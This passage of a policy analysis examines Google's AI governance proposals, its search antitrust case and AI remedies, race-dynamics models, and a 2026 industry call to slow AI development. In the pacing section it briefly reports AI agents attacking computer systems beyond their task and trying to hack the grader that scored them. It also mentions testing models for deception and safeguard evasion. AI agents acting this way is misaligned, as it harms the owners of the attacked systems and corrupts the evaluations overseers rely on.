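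Google also wants "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions", which resembles Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to reserve some decisions for people. This oversight would keep a person involved when a company hires or dismisses someone, but it wouldn't stop the company from employing fewer people.

On inequality, Google accepts that AI "might concentrate wealth" but suggests it could also narrow the gap between white-collar and blue-collar pay. Both could happen at once. If an accountant's pay fell from 100 to 70 while an electrician's rose from 60 to 65, the gap between them would shrink from 40 to 5. But their combined pay would drop from 160 to 135, and the lost 25 might go to the owners of AI companies. Google proposes no tax, public fund or other measure that would affect how wealth is distributed.

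### Companions and consciousness

The most specific requests in the white paper concern children. Google wants federal rules that would stop chatbots from promoting emotional dependency in young users or showing them romantic and sexual content. The rules would also require platforms to ban game-like features and unpredictable rewards that encourage unhealthy use, and require chatbots to pause and show crisis resources when a user asks about suicide or self-harm.

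These requests clearly pass the test. Google attributes the harm to features that companies design to keep children engaged, and it asks for rules that would also bind its competitors. A company that removed such features on its own might lose young users to one that kept them.

But Shah and colleagues' concern about companions wasn't limited to children, and a lonely adult can become just as dependent. Google asks for no comparable protection for adults. Adults should be free to choose companions that other people think are bad for them, which is a reason to treat them differently from children, but a ban on unpredictable rewards would leave them that freedom.

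The same part of the white paper contains Google's position on AI consciousness. In the summary, Google wants the law to require "disclaimers stating chatbots are not sentient". In the detailed section, it asks for less: chatbots should not claim to be people and should regularly remind children that chatbots aren't people.

The difference matters because whether an AI system could be conscious is an open question, which Shah and colleagues list among the problems they leave for later. If some future system were sentient, a law with the stronger wording would require every company to deny it, making the public less likely to notice. Companies would already have a financial reason to deny it, because a sentient product might have a claim to better treatment. The added risk is probably small, since the notices are for children and may well be true of today's chatbots. A reminder that a chatbot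 isn't a person would protect children about as well.

### Trust in what people read and see

Google wants Congress to require AI-generated content to carry a watermark that software can detect, such as Google's own SynthID, and a tamper-resistant record of where the file came from, such as C2PA, an industry standard Google helped develop. Google has a commercial interest in a law that favours its own technology. But the requirement would also address a coordination problem, because someone who wants to deceive people will choose whichever service leaves no mark.

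Google warns that labels can also mislead, because people may assume that anything without one is real. Suppose half of 1,000 images come from AI, and 90% of those carry a watermark. Only 50 of the 550 unmarked images, or about 9%, are AI-generated, compared with half of all the images. People would be right to trust unmarked images more, but that trust would make the 50 unmarked AI images more convincing. Google would therefore rather have platforms give users context than rely on labels alone.

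The proposal covers images, video and audio, but not text. Shah and colleagues worry about a world where AI generates most information, and much of that would be text. Readers also can't tell whether something is true just from knowing that AI wrote it.

Trust also depends on who can afford to check facts. Gondwe describes a local newsroom that loses visitors and advertising because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting, even though they don't clearly copy any one article. Google supports voluntary deals with publishers and lets websites opt out of training. But it wants training on public web pages to remain fair use, which means developers need no permission and owe no payment. This position probably makes independent reporting harder to preserve, because a rule requiring all developers to pay could return some money to publishers, though it's unclear how much would reach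 reporters.

### Surveillance, democracy and moral advice

The white paper's section on privacy covers the data that people give to companies. Google supports new technical standards and tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. The section doesn't discuss government use of AI to watch citizens, which Shah and colleagues feared would help dictatorships last. Even a company that perfectly protects its users' data could sell software for tracking dissidents to a government.

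Google also takes no position in the white paper on how AI might strain democratic institutions, other than through its effect on information, or on what happens if everyone asks the same assistant for moral advice. How easily people can choose a different assistant depends partly on competition, and Google has discussed competition in AI in court.

Some of these subjects appear in Hassabis's personal essay from July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asks which values people want to live by, and what meaning and purpose will be once AI can do most things. He writes that technologists alone should not answer these questions, which is reasonable, but he doesn't ask any government to act on them.

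### A regulator that industry would fund

Google calls its proposed regulator a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Industry would pay for it, and a federal agency would supervise it. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Google modelled the proposal partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

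Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Each member would publish its own safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, attest to the FARO that it had followed that framework. Auditors would check this once a year. Once the FARO had settled on technical standards, auditors could test the models directly.

At first, a company with a weak framework would pass an audit as easily as one with a strong framework, and perhaps more easily, because vague promises are harder to break. Companies could also respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so customers couldn't use it to compare developers. Gondwe would publish summaries of the findings and give public-interest representatives a majority on the board.

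It is also unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Walker called the audits "voluntary" when he introduced the plan in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). But in the white paper, Google compares the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules and suggests that audits of companies' models might eventually become mandatory. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) read the plan as a system in which developers certify themselves and the government has no discretionary power to block a release.

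Even so, common standards would help against cyberattacks and biological weapons, because attackers can switch to the least protected model. A FARO could eventually raise the minimum level of protection for everyone.

Google is much less clear about races between developers. It writes that a FARO could address "coordination problems" in the industry, but doesn't explain what they are. It also wants the board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". There it treats competition as a reason to hurry and doesn't suggest that it might make developers careless. Google therefore gets no credit for addressing race dynamics, although a FARO with strong standards could well reduce them.

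### Hassabis's stronger version

Hassabis published his essay on 14 July 2026, 19 days after the white paper, while he was still Google DeepMind's chief executive. He does identify the mechanism behind these harms, writing that AI companies are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that progress is outpacing researchers' understanding of the technology. He wants the United States to set up a standards body, also modelled on FINRA, that would test models itself with help from federal agencies and national laboratories.

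The tests would cover dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. AI companies would help write them at first. Eventually the body would develop its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the board. The two proposals differ in several ways:

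| | Google, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would join | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Organisations whose models reach set scores on benchmarks |
| Before a release | The company attests that it followed its own framework | The body tests the model, up to 30 days ahead |
| Compulsory? | Audits start as voluntary and might become compulsory | Testing starts as voluntary and could then become a condition of entering the US market |
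| Board | Independent and industry members | Mostly independent members |
| Slowing development | No provision | The body could coordinate a slowdown |

The compulsory stage would bind rivals fairly equally. Hassabis would apply the rules to frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights are downloadable. Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier.

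The two-firm race shows why it matters that testing is compulsory. Against a careful rival, rushing was worth 81 and caution 49.5. If careful models always pass the test, rushed models fail with probability *q*, and a firm whose model fails loses the race, then rushing is worth 81 · (1 − *q*). This is less than 49.5 once *q* is above about 39%, and caution is then also the better choice against a rival that rushes. A test could therefore miss more than half of rushed models and still make both firms careful, as long as neither can skip it. Real tests would check for dangerous behaviour rather than haste, so a rushed model might pass by luck.

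During the voluntary stage, a careful company would gain much less protection, because its rival could stay out. Even 30 days is a long time in this industry, given that Google launched four Gemini 4 models within 36 days in the autumn of 2026. At least one large competitor, Meta, might well refuse to join. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, relayed reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against such a body. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Meta rejects reviews before release and argues that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead.

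The compulsory version would have gaps too. It would apply when a company releases a model, so a developer could still use an untested model internally to speed up its own research, which may be the most important part of a race. A foreign developer could skip the test if it didn't need American customers. And if the body raised its benchmarks to keep up with the best models, a model that counted as dangerous this year might be exempt next year. That would be a serious flaw. Hassabis told Axios that today's cyber capabilities, and worse ones, could be available in open-source models within 18 months.

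Some experts worry about industry funding. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy discuss the proposal in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. According to a Chinese summary of their article, Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), they fear that a badly designed body would become the industry's own certification department. They want to separate writing standards from testing models, and to monitor models continuously instead of certifying them once. They also point out that tests of frontier models will reveal information of interest to intelligence agencies, which financial inspections never did, so the body would need secure ways to handle secrets from the start. They think these problems should be solved while the body is being designed and don't justify delaying it.

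### Did Google adopt the proposal?

Axios reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival laboratories and European officials. He also signed his essay with his job title. Both make the essay better evidence of Google's position than his later post on X about pacing.

But Axios also called the essay a "personal manifesto", and Hassabis published it on his own Substack page. Google had set out its official position in the white paper less than three weeks earlier, and that position did not include compulsory tests before release or a coordinated slowdown. When Pielemeier and colleagues compared what five companies wanted in November 2026, they listed only the white paper as a source for Google, although they used personal essays by the heads of Anthropic and Meta. The best reading is that Google officially supports a federally supervised regulator,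 and that the stronger requests are Hassabis's own.

By September, Google was reportedly working on a standards body that would be weaker than either proposal. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was developing the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight, citing people familiar with the plan. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

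Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the three companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. The proposed authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, but nobody had specified how it would enforce them.

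Without a regulator behind it, the body would resemble the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme more than the more successful nuclear one. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, by Wheeler, published by the Brookings Institution, also argues against relying on the industry to regulate itself. A voluntary body might still be useful if it wrote good tests that a government could later make compulsory, but until then a company that disliked the standards could refuse to join.

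### The dropped pledge on weapons and surveillance

On 4 February 2025, Google revised its AI Principles, the ethical guidelines for its own work. Kollewe (2025), in *Google owner drops pledge not to use AI for making weapons*, reported for The Guardian that the company had dropped its promise not to use AI for purposes such as developing weapons and surveillance tools. It had also stopped ruling out technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Google still has AI Principles, and *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) introduces an account of how it applies them to its products.

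In their post about the change, Hassabis and Manyika cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and equality. They also welcomed international work on common principles (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025). On the same day, Google DeepMind also loosened its Frontier Safety Framework, announcing a version that made its own caution depend on what other developers did.

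Under the three-way test, dropping the pledge counts as silence, since withdrawing a promise of self-restraint does little to change rivals' incentives. But when Hassabis and Manyika claim that democracies should lead, they tell governments to treat AI as a contest to win, and they attach no measure that would restrain both sides. That strengthens the competition between states, so it works against reducing the risk.

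### Should democracies lead?

Hassabis and Manyika stated their conclusion in a sentence, but one can reconstruct an argument for it. Some country will have the most capable military AI. If Google refuses to help its own government, the armed forces will buy from someone else or fall behind, and the world will have about as much military AI as before. It is better for a democracy to lead, since voters, courts and journalists can hold it to account. A leading democracy would also have more influence over international rules.

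A lead could even make AI development safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful without falling behind. Similarly, if the most responsible country leads by a wide margin, it has time to test its systems.

The reply is that two rivals can't both lead. If American companies and officials say they must stay ahead, China's government has a reason to speed up. Americans can then point to China's progress as proof that they were right to hurry. Writing about the 2026 white paper, Gondwe warns that if speed becomes a national priority, a regulator that delays a model can look like a threat to American competitiveness, and a company's release schedule can become part of the national interest.

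One blog post probably added very little to a race that was already under way, though nobody can say exactly how much. The argument about accountability is also sound within limits, but it justifies dropping the pledge on weapons much better than dropping the one on surveillance. A democracy may need advanced weapons to deter an attack, but surveillance tools can threaten its own citizens and weaken the accountability that made its lead in AI desirable.

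The argument also treats a country as a single team. The United States could be years ahead of China while Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were only weeks apart. Each company would then still have a reason to cut its safety testing, and the country's lead would not make them more cautious unless a common rule required all of them to use the extra time for safety work.

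## What do Google's antitrust defences imply for structural risk?

Google also argues about competition and American leadership in court, where a judge can order it to change its behaviour. Its biggest case began in October 2020, when the US Justice Department and a group of states sued it over internet search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected a monopoly by paying browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) puts these payments at more than $26 billion a year.

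Default placement brought Google more searches, and data from those searches helped it improve its results. Better results attracted more users and advertisers, and Google spent some of the extra revenue on the next round of default deals. In his September 2025 remedies decision, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta concluded that striking out the illegal contract terms would not be enough, because many phone makers and browser developers would keep choosing Google for its quality, which the illegal deals had helped it build. Google's dominance is therefore partly structural, because obeying the law from now on wouldn't undo the advantage Google gained by breaking it.

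### How AI entered the search case

When the case went to trial in 2023, no witness described generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content) as a near-term threat to search engines. At the remedies hearing in spring 2025, the very first witness did. Mehta wrote that this "changed the course of this case". He now had to restore competition in search and also stop Google from carrying its dominance over into generative AI. The government asked for a long list of measures, and he granted some of them:

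| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sell the Chrome browser | Refused |
| End exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app | Ordered |
| Stop paying for default placement | Refused for now |
| Share search data with rivals | Ordered in a narrower form, with AI companies eligible |
| Supply rivals with search results and text adverts | Ordered for five years |
| Let publishers opt out of Google's AI training | Refused |
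| Give advance notice of certain investments and acquisitions | Refused |

Google had proposed most of the limits on exclusive deals, including those for Gemini. Weeks before the hearing, it had released three Android partners from contract terms that restricted their promotion of rival AI assistants. Under the order, Google can still pay a phone maker to install Gemini. But it can't make Gemini a condition of getting its Play app store, forbid the phone maker from installing a rival chatbot, or tie payments to keeping Gemini in place for more than a year. Google wanted these limits to last three years, but Mehta set the term at six.

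The data remedy matters to AI companies because chatbots often look up web pages before they answer, which makes their answers more current and accurate. To do this they need a search index, a database of pages from across the web. OpenAI's Nick Turley testified that the company wanted to answer 80% of queries from its own index. The other 20% are much harder because they include rare questions whose best sources are obscure. Turley said access to the data behind Google's index would speed up the work. OpenAI had earlier asked Google for a partnership to supply ChatGPT with search results, and Google declined.

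Apple's Eddy Cue, a witness for Google, gave the remedy some of its best support. Mehta asked what it would take for a competitor to challenge Google as the default in Apple's Safari browser. Cue didn't think any existing search engine could do it, but thought AI companies might if they had bigger search indexes.

Mehta ordered Google to give qualified rivals a single snapshot of part of its index, plus some data on what users search for and click on. Rivals have to pay for this data, and Google doesn't have to hand over data that mainly reflects its own engineering. Rivals can also buy Google's search results while they build their own systems, but for no more than 40% of their queries in the first year and a falling share after that.

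### Google's arguments and the judge's answers

Google most often argues that AI has made its markets fiercely competitive. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, complained that the 2024 ruling overlooked "intense competition we face from established players and well-funded start-ups".

Mehta agreed with Google about generative AI. He found that developers kept overtaking one another, that Google's models had no distinct advantage, and that capital was plentiful. OpenAI alone had recently raised $40 billion. He disagreed about search, where he found that no rival had taken market share from Google and no new one had entered. Both findings seem right. The first helped Google a great deal, as it was part of the reason he let the payments for default placement continue.

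Intense competition can coexist with very unequal market shares. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini about 140 million, or roughly 70% and 8% of the total across the six chatbots it counted. These figures are old for a fast-moving industry, but they show that Google was a challenger in chatbots while it was defending a monopoly in search.

Google also argues that the remedies would hold back innovation and weaken the United States. According to Mulholland, forcing Google to share data and search results would discourage competitors from building their own products, and so stifle "the innovation that keeps the U.S. at the forefront of global technology". In court, Google added that restrictions beyond those it proposed would unfairly hinder it in AI.

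Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, argued that a company invests less if it has to share the results, and that its rivals invest less if they can use its work. He accepted that sharing would "speed things up" for rivals, but expected some loss of innovation. Judge Mehta narrowed the remedy partly because of this argument, but doubted that Google would cut its investment much, since the "ongoing GenAI arms race" would force it to spend billions just to keep up.

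Judge Mehta relied on the AI race to keep Google investing. That would alarm someone worried about race dynamics, because the same pressure could lead Google to shorten its safety tests. He was probably right about investment, which was the question he was answering.

The argument about American leadership is weaker than the one about incentives. The likely recipients Mehta discussed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, are American. A recipient must also pose no risk to US national security, which would probably rule out a Chinese developer. Sharing could therefore reduce Google's lead over other American companies without reducing the country's lead over China. To prove a national loss, Google would need to show that its own investment would fall by more than its American rivals' progress would rise.

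Google's third argument is that sharing would "risk Americans' privacy", as Mulholland put it. The concern is serious for users' searches and clicks, because a person's search history can reveal a lot even without a name attached. It is much weaker for the index snapshot, which mostly describes public web pages. Mehta responded by limiting who can receive the data. Recipients have to meet security standards and accept regular audits by a technical committee. These safeguards reduce the danger, but sharing still creates more copies of sensitive data that somebody could steal.

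### Are AI companies Google's rivals?

On appeal, Google wants the entire judgment thrown out. It also asks, more narrowly, that AI companies such as OpenAI receive no data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google points out that the 2024 ruling was about search engines, that chatbots were not part of the markets Mehta had defined, and that the illegal deals were not aimed at them. Google also says AI companies are thriving without any need to "free-ride on Google's success", according to AppleInsider's *Google's 20b Safari search deal with Apple was fair and square*.

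Google's first argument is that chatbots compete with it hard enough to make a remedy unnecessary, so it is odd for Google to also say that they aren't the kind of competitor a remedy should help. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a product can threaten a market from outside it, as digital cameras threatened film. Lawyers also routinely make arguments that a court can accept separately.

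Mehta relied on the Microsoft case of the early 2000s. The courts had found that Microsoft illegally protected Windows from certain kinds of software, and then extended the remedy to newer server technology that posed a similar threat. Mehta reasoned that chatbots, like search engines, can answer a broad range of questions, and that Google was building AI into its search results. He therefore changed the definition of an eligible competitor to include companies with AI products, provided that they plan to compete in or with the search markets.

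Google replies that the Microsoft remedy was meant to help rival operating systems, whereas chatbots don't help other search engines compete. The U.S. Department of Justice answers that chatbots are potential replacements for Google Search, which strengthens the case for including them. It also notes that Google itself had proposed limits on exclusive deals for Gemini, so that AI products could "compete on the merits for distribution", and argues that Google hasn't explained why one kind of remedy can cover AI and another can't. That is a good point, although agreeing to supply a rival is a much bigger step than agreeing to stop excluding it.

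### A fight over payments

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026 and asked to pause the data and search-result remedies during the appeal. The government wants the appeals court to order the payment ban that Mehta refused. By late October the court had not scheduled oral argument, though both sides had asked to be heard as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In the trial court, the two sides were still arguing about how to carry out the existing order, and Google claimed that the enforcers' proposals went further than Mehta had intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

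Google's central defence is that it won its default deals fairly. It told the appeals court, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government agrees with the principle but denies that Google competed this way.

Mehta allowed the payments to continue mainly because a ban could badly hurt phone makers and small browsers, and could harm consumers through more expensive phones and less innovation. Mozilla feared that a ban might put Firefox out of business. Mehta thought the risk of allowing the payments was more acceptable now that AI companies had the money and technology to challenge Google, and said he might reconsider if competition didn't recover.

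Critics think the judge gave AI too much weight in his ruling. In ProMarket, people who filed a brief with the appeals court wrote that his logic ignored history and today's AI market dynamics. They trace Google's cloud computing business to the profits of its search monopoly. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies leave the conduct at the centre of the case largely untouched. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes state enforcers' warning that Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

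The U.S. Department of Justice adds that "a competitive window may close" if Google can use its profits to hold off AI companies. This claim is about structural change as well as market share. If chatbots become the main way people find information, whoever controls the default position could keep it for another decade.

### Advertising, Europe and Britain

The other big American case, in which AI plays a smaller part, concerns the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. In September 2026 a federal judge in Virginia refused to break up that business and instead restricted how Google can favour its own services (Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal. US enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a big technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not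 A Close Call'*. For now, if American courts reduce concentration, they will probably have to do it through rules about conduct, such as data sharing.

European regulators have taken up two questions that Mehta also faced. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest online platforms. One issue was whether AI chatbots should be eligible for the data. A parallel proceeding concerned rival AI services' access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

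Regulators are also examining which uses of their content publishers can refuse. In December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Google used publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided in October 2025 that Google's position in search was strong enough to justify special rules. The decision covered the AI answers inside Google Search but not the Gemini assistant. The authority later proposed letting publishers keep their content out of those AI answers.

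Mehta had refused a similar request because it was unrelated to the illegal default deals. That is a sensible limit on what a court can do after a particular violation, but it means American publishers need a different lawsuit or a new law to get what a European regulator can consider directly.

### What sharing data could do to a race

Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows how adding competitors could backfire. If nobody knows how capable anyone is, capability matters moderately (μ = 2) and hostility is at half its maximum (*e* = 0.5), the model gives these results:

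| Developers | Each one's chance of finishing first | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% |

A remedy that increased the number of serious developers from four to six would make any one of them less likely to end up in control of the technology, but it would also raise the chance of disaster from zero to a third. Blocking the remedy would avoid that danger but leave control with one of a smaller group.

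Search data alone is unlikely to create a new developer of this kind, because training a leading model also takes chips, researchers and a lot of money. Perplexity, one possible recipient of the data, builds on other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic train their own, but they were already racing. The data would mainly change the gap between existing competitors.

The model can represent this as well. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses the safety level

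*s* = Δ / *e*

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If the leader took any more care, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With hostility at its maximum (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster. If shared data helped the runner-up close the gap to 0.5, the chance would rise to 50%.

Both effects reverse if the data goes to the leader. ChatGPT had far more users than Gemini in early 2025, and Mehta's definition of a qualified competitor sets no upper limit on size. More users don't make a company's models more capable, but they bring in revenue that can pay for training. If Google's data helped a leader extend its advantage from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 20%, but a remedy for concentration in search would have helped to concentrate control of AI in one company.

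Helping a trailing company catch up could sometimes reduce both risks, by making the race safer and spreading control more widely. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a trailing competitor sometimes stops taking risks with safety once it catches up.

The remedy probably has little effect on the race. A better index helps a chatbot find an obscure web page, which has little to do with whether its developer tests the next model for dangerous capabilities. The extra revenue might matter more, but OpenAI was already raising tens of billions of dollars without Google's data. The remedy is likely to have a larger effect on concentration, because it more directly changes who controls how people find information. Blocking the remedy would leave Google with more power over search and still racing against OpenAI and Anthropic.

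Someone worried mainly about AI races therefore has little reason to support Google's appeal on this point. They would have more reason if the remedy gave rivals something scarce and central to training, such as advanced chips or the weights of a leading model.

### Other remedies, other effects

The ban on exclusive deals might reduce both risks. If the winner can get exclusive deals on every phone for years, very little is left for anyone else, which gives every company more reason to rush. Suppose the loser of the two-firm race kept part of the prize of 100 unless there was a disaster. A firm with a careful rival would then do better by being cautious once the loser's part reached about 44. A ban on exclusive deals for chatbots wouldn't divide the prize nearly that evenly, but it would make second place worth a little more.

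The effect of a payment ban is harder to judge. Google paid Apple about $20 billion for default placement in 2022. Mehta expected that after a ban, many companies would keep Google as the default without being paid, because their customers prefer it. Google would then save billions, at least at first, and could spend the money on AI. If AI companies later won some of the default positions, they would take market share from Google. A ban could therefore intensify the AI race in the short run, before it reduced concentration.

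| Remedy | Effect on concentration | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusive deals for Gemini | Reduces it | Probably eases it slightly |
| Search data for AI companies | Reduces it in search; could increase it in AI | Probably intensifies it slightly |
| No payments for defaults | Reduces it if rivals win defaults | Could intensify it at first |

These effects depend on details missing from the models, including how much of any extra money a company would spend on safety. They are still a reason not to treat "more competition" or "less competition" as a safety policy, because safety also depends on what the companies are competing over and what the remedy gives them.

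Google's requests can be judged separately. It proposed limits on exclusive deals for Gemini, which are one cause of concentration, and said the limits would let AI products compete for distribution. This counts as addressing the risk, although Google made the proposal after losing the case and wanted no further remedies. Its effort to overturn the data remedy works against reducing concentration, whatever its reasons. Google does not discuss races between developers in its public case for the appeal. Keeping data from rivals might slow some of them a little, but Google presents rapid innovation as something to protect.

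### Did anyone mention AI risk?

The participants discussed power in AI in terms of market power. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its remedies brief that, without remedies, Google would use its advantage in search to stifle competition in generative AI. Mehta accepted a version of this argument when he ruled that Google must not repeat its search strategy with Gemini.

The main documents don't mention the possibility that competition could make AI developers careless. The remedies opinion has no heading on AI safety. Neither Mehta's reasons for including AI companies nor his general justification for sharing data mentions catastrophic accidents or a race to the bottom. Government lawyers defend including AI companies entirely on competition grounds, and Google's post about its appeal doesn't raise the subject either. The transcript of the remedies hearing runs to more than 4,900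 pages, so a witness may have raised it without affecting the outcome.

The closest anyone came to a safety condition was the rule that recipients must not endanger national security. That could keep data from a hostile state, but it wouldn't require an American recipient to test its models. Mehta would have had trouble requiring such tests, because antitrust remedies have to fit the violation, and Google's violation had nothing to do with unsafe AI. He also wrote that the court had no expertise in the engineering of generative AI, which is a good reason for it not to regulate AI safety.

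Google's lawyers aren't to blame for leaving out catastrophic risk, since the court asked only whether Google had broken competition law and how to repair the damage. Google may also be right about parts of the law. Companies don't generally have to help their competitors, and in 2024 Mehta himself rejected a claim that Google should have given Microsoft's adverts equal treatment in one of its tools. If the appeals court decides that AI companies have no right to Google's data, its decision could be legally correct and still leave more power with Google.

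Side effects on the public can still matter in these cases. Mehta gave them decisive weight when he refused the payment ban, even though he thought a ban could help restore competition. A future court could in principle give similar weight to evidence that a remedy would make AI development more dangerous.

In its appeal, the U.S. Department of Justice argues that a court must first find a remedy that effectively restores competition. The court may consider hardship to others, or other public interests, only when choosing between effective remedies. If the appeals court agrees, a judge who believed that a remedy would worsen an AI race would still have to order it unless another effective one was available.

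## What did Google do when AI companies proposed slowing down together?

Judge Mehta treated competition between AI companies as a reason to go easier on Google. A year later, the heads of several of those companies said AI was advancing too fast and they wanted to slow down together. Within a week, four customers sued the companies under the Sherman Act, the law the government had used in its search case. Google was one of the defendants, although its public role was little more than a post by Hassabis.

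### Nine hours on a Saturday

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the morning of 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

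Amodei also named the structural problem, writing that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. Under the pacing he describes, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they can check whether the developer keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei admitted that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, particularly China's.

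According to Berkowitz, the replies came quickly. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis posted at 7 p.m. that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". This was consistent with his July proposal for a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown.

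Hassabis didn't say that Google would do anything differently. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators straight away and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Those promises are modest, but outsiders can check whether the companies keep them.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control. But waiting wouldn't prove that, because a sincere firm has almost as much reason to wait for its rivals as a cynical one. In the two-firm race, a firm's expected payoff falls from 45 to 9.9 if it alone is careful.

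### What would hold a pact together?

Suppose the two firms promise each other to be careful. Each expects 49.5 if both keep the promise, and 81 if it alone breaks it. Now add evaluators who sometimes catch a firm that is secretly rushing. When they do, its rival starts rushing too, and both are back to 45. If the evaluators catch cheating with probability *q*, a cheat can expect

81 · (1 − *q*) + 45 · *q*

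which is less than 49.5 only if *q* is above 87.5%. Evaluators who visit twice a year are unlikely to manage that. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and the example suggests he is right to want them inside the companies full time. A fine for cheating would lower the required detection rate, but a private pact has no regulator to impose one.

Competition with China also limits the plan. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, or the Chinese projects would pull ahead. But he hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. If the lead were six months, the companies couldn't gain a year by themselves, and the second step of the plan would depend heavily on the third.

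Amodei knows that the third step is hard. He thinks countries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit how fast AI improves itself would be harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is useful, but it makes the limit look slightly easier to verify than it would be, because satellites could count missile silos and nobody has an equally good way to monitor a rival's research.

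### Google's part in the talks

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports that the three companies' talks about a standards body began before the essay. So Google was cooperating with its rivals before any of them publicly proposed slowing down.

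Lehane compared the companies' work to safety cooperation between airlines, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He didn't say that they had agreed to slow down, and airlines can warn each other about a faulty part without agreeing to fly less. Lehane was speaking for OpenAI, and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. His remark is good evidence that Google took part in safety talks, but it gives little indication of what Google wanted from them.

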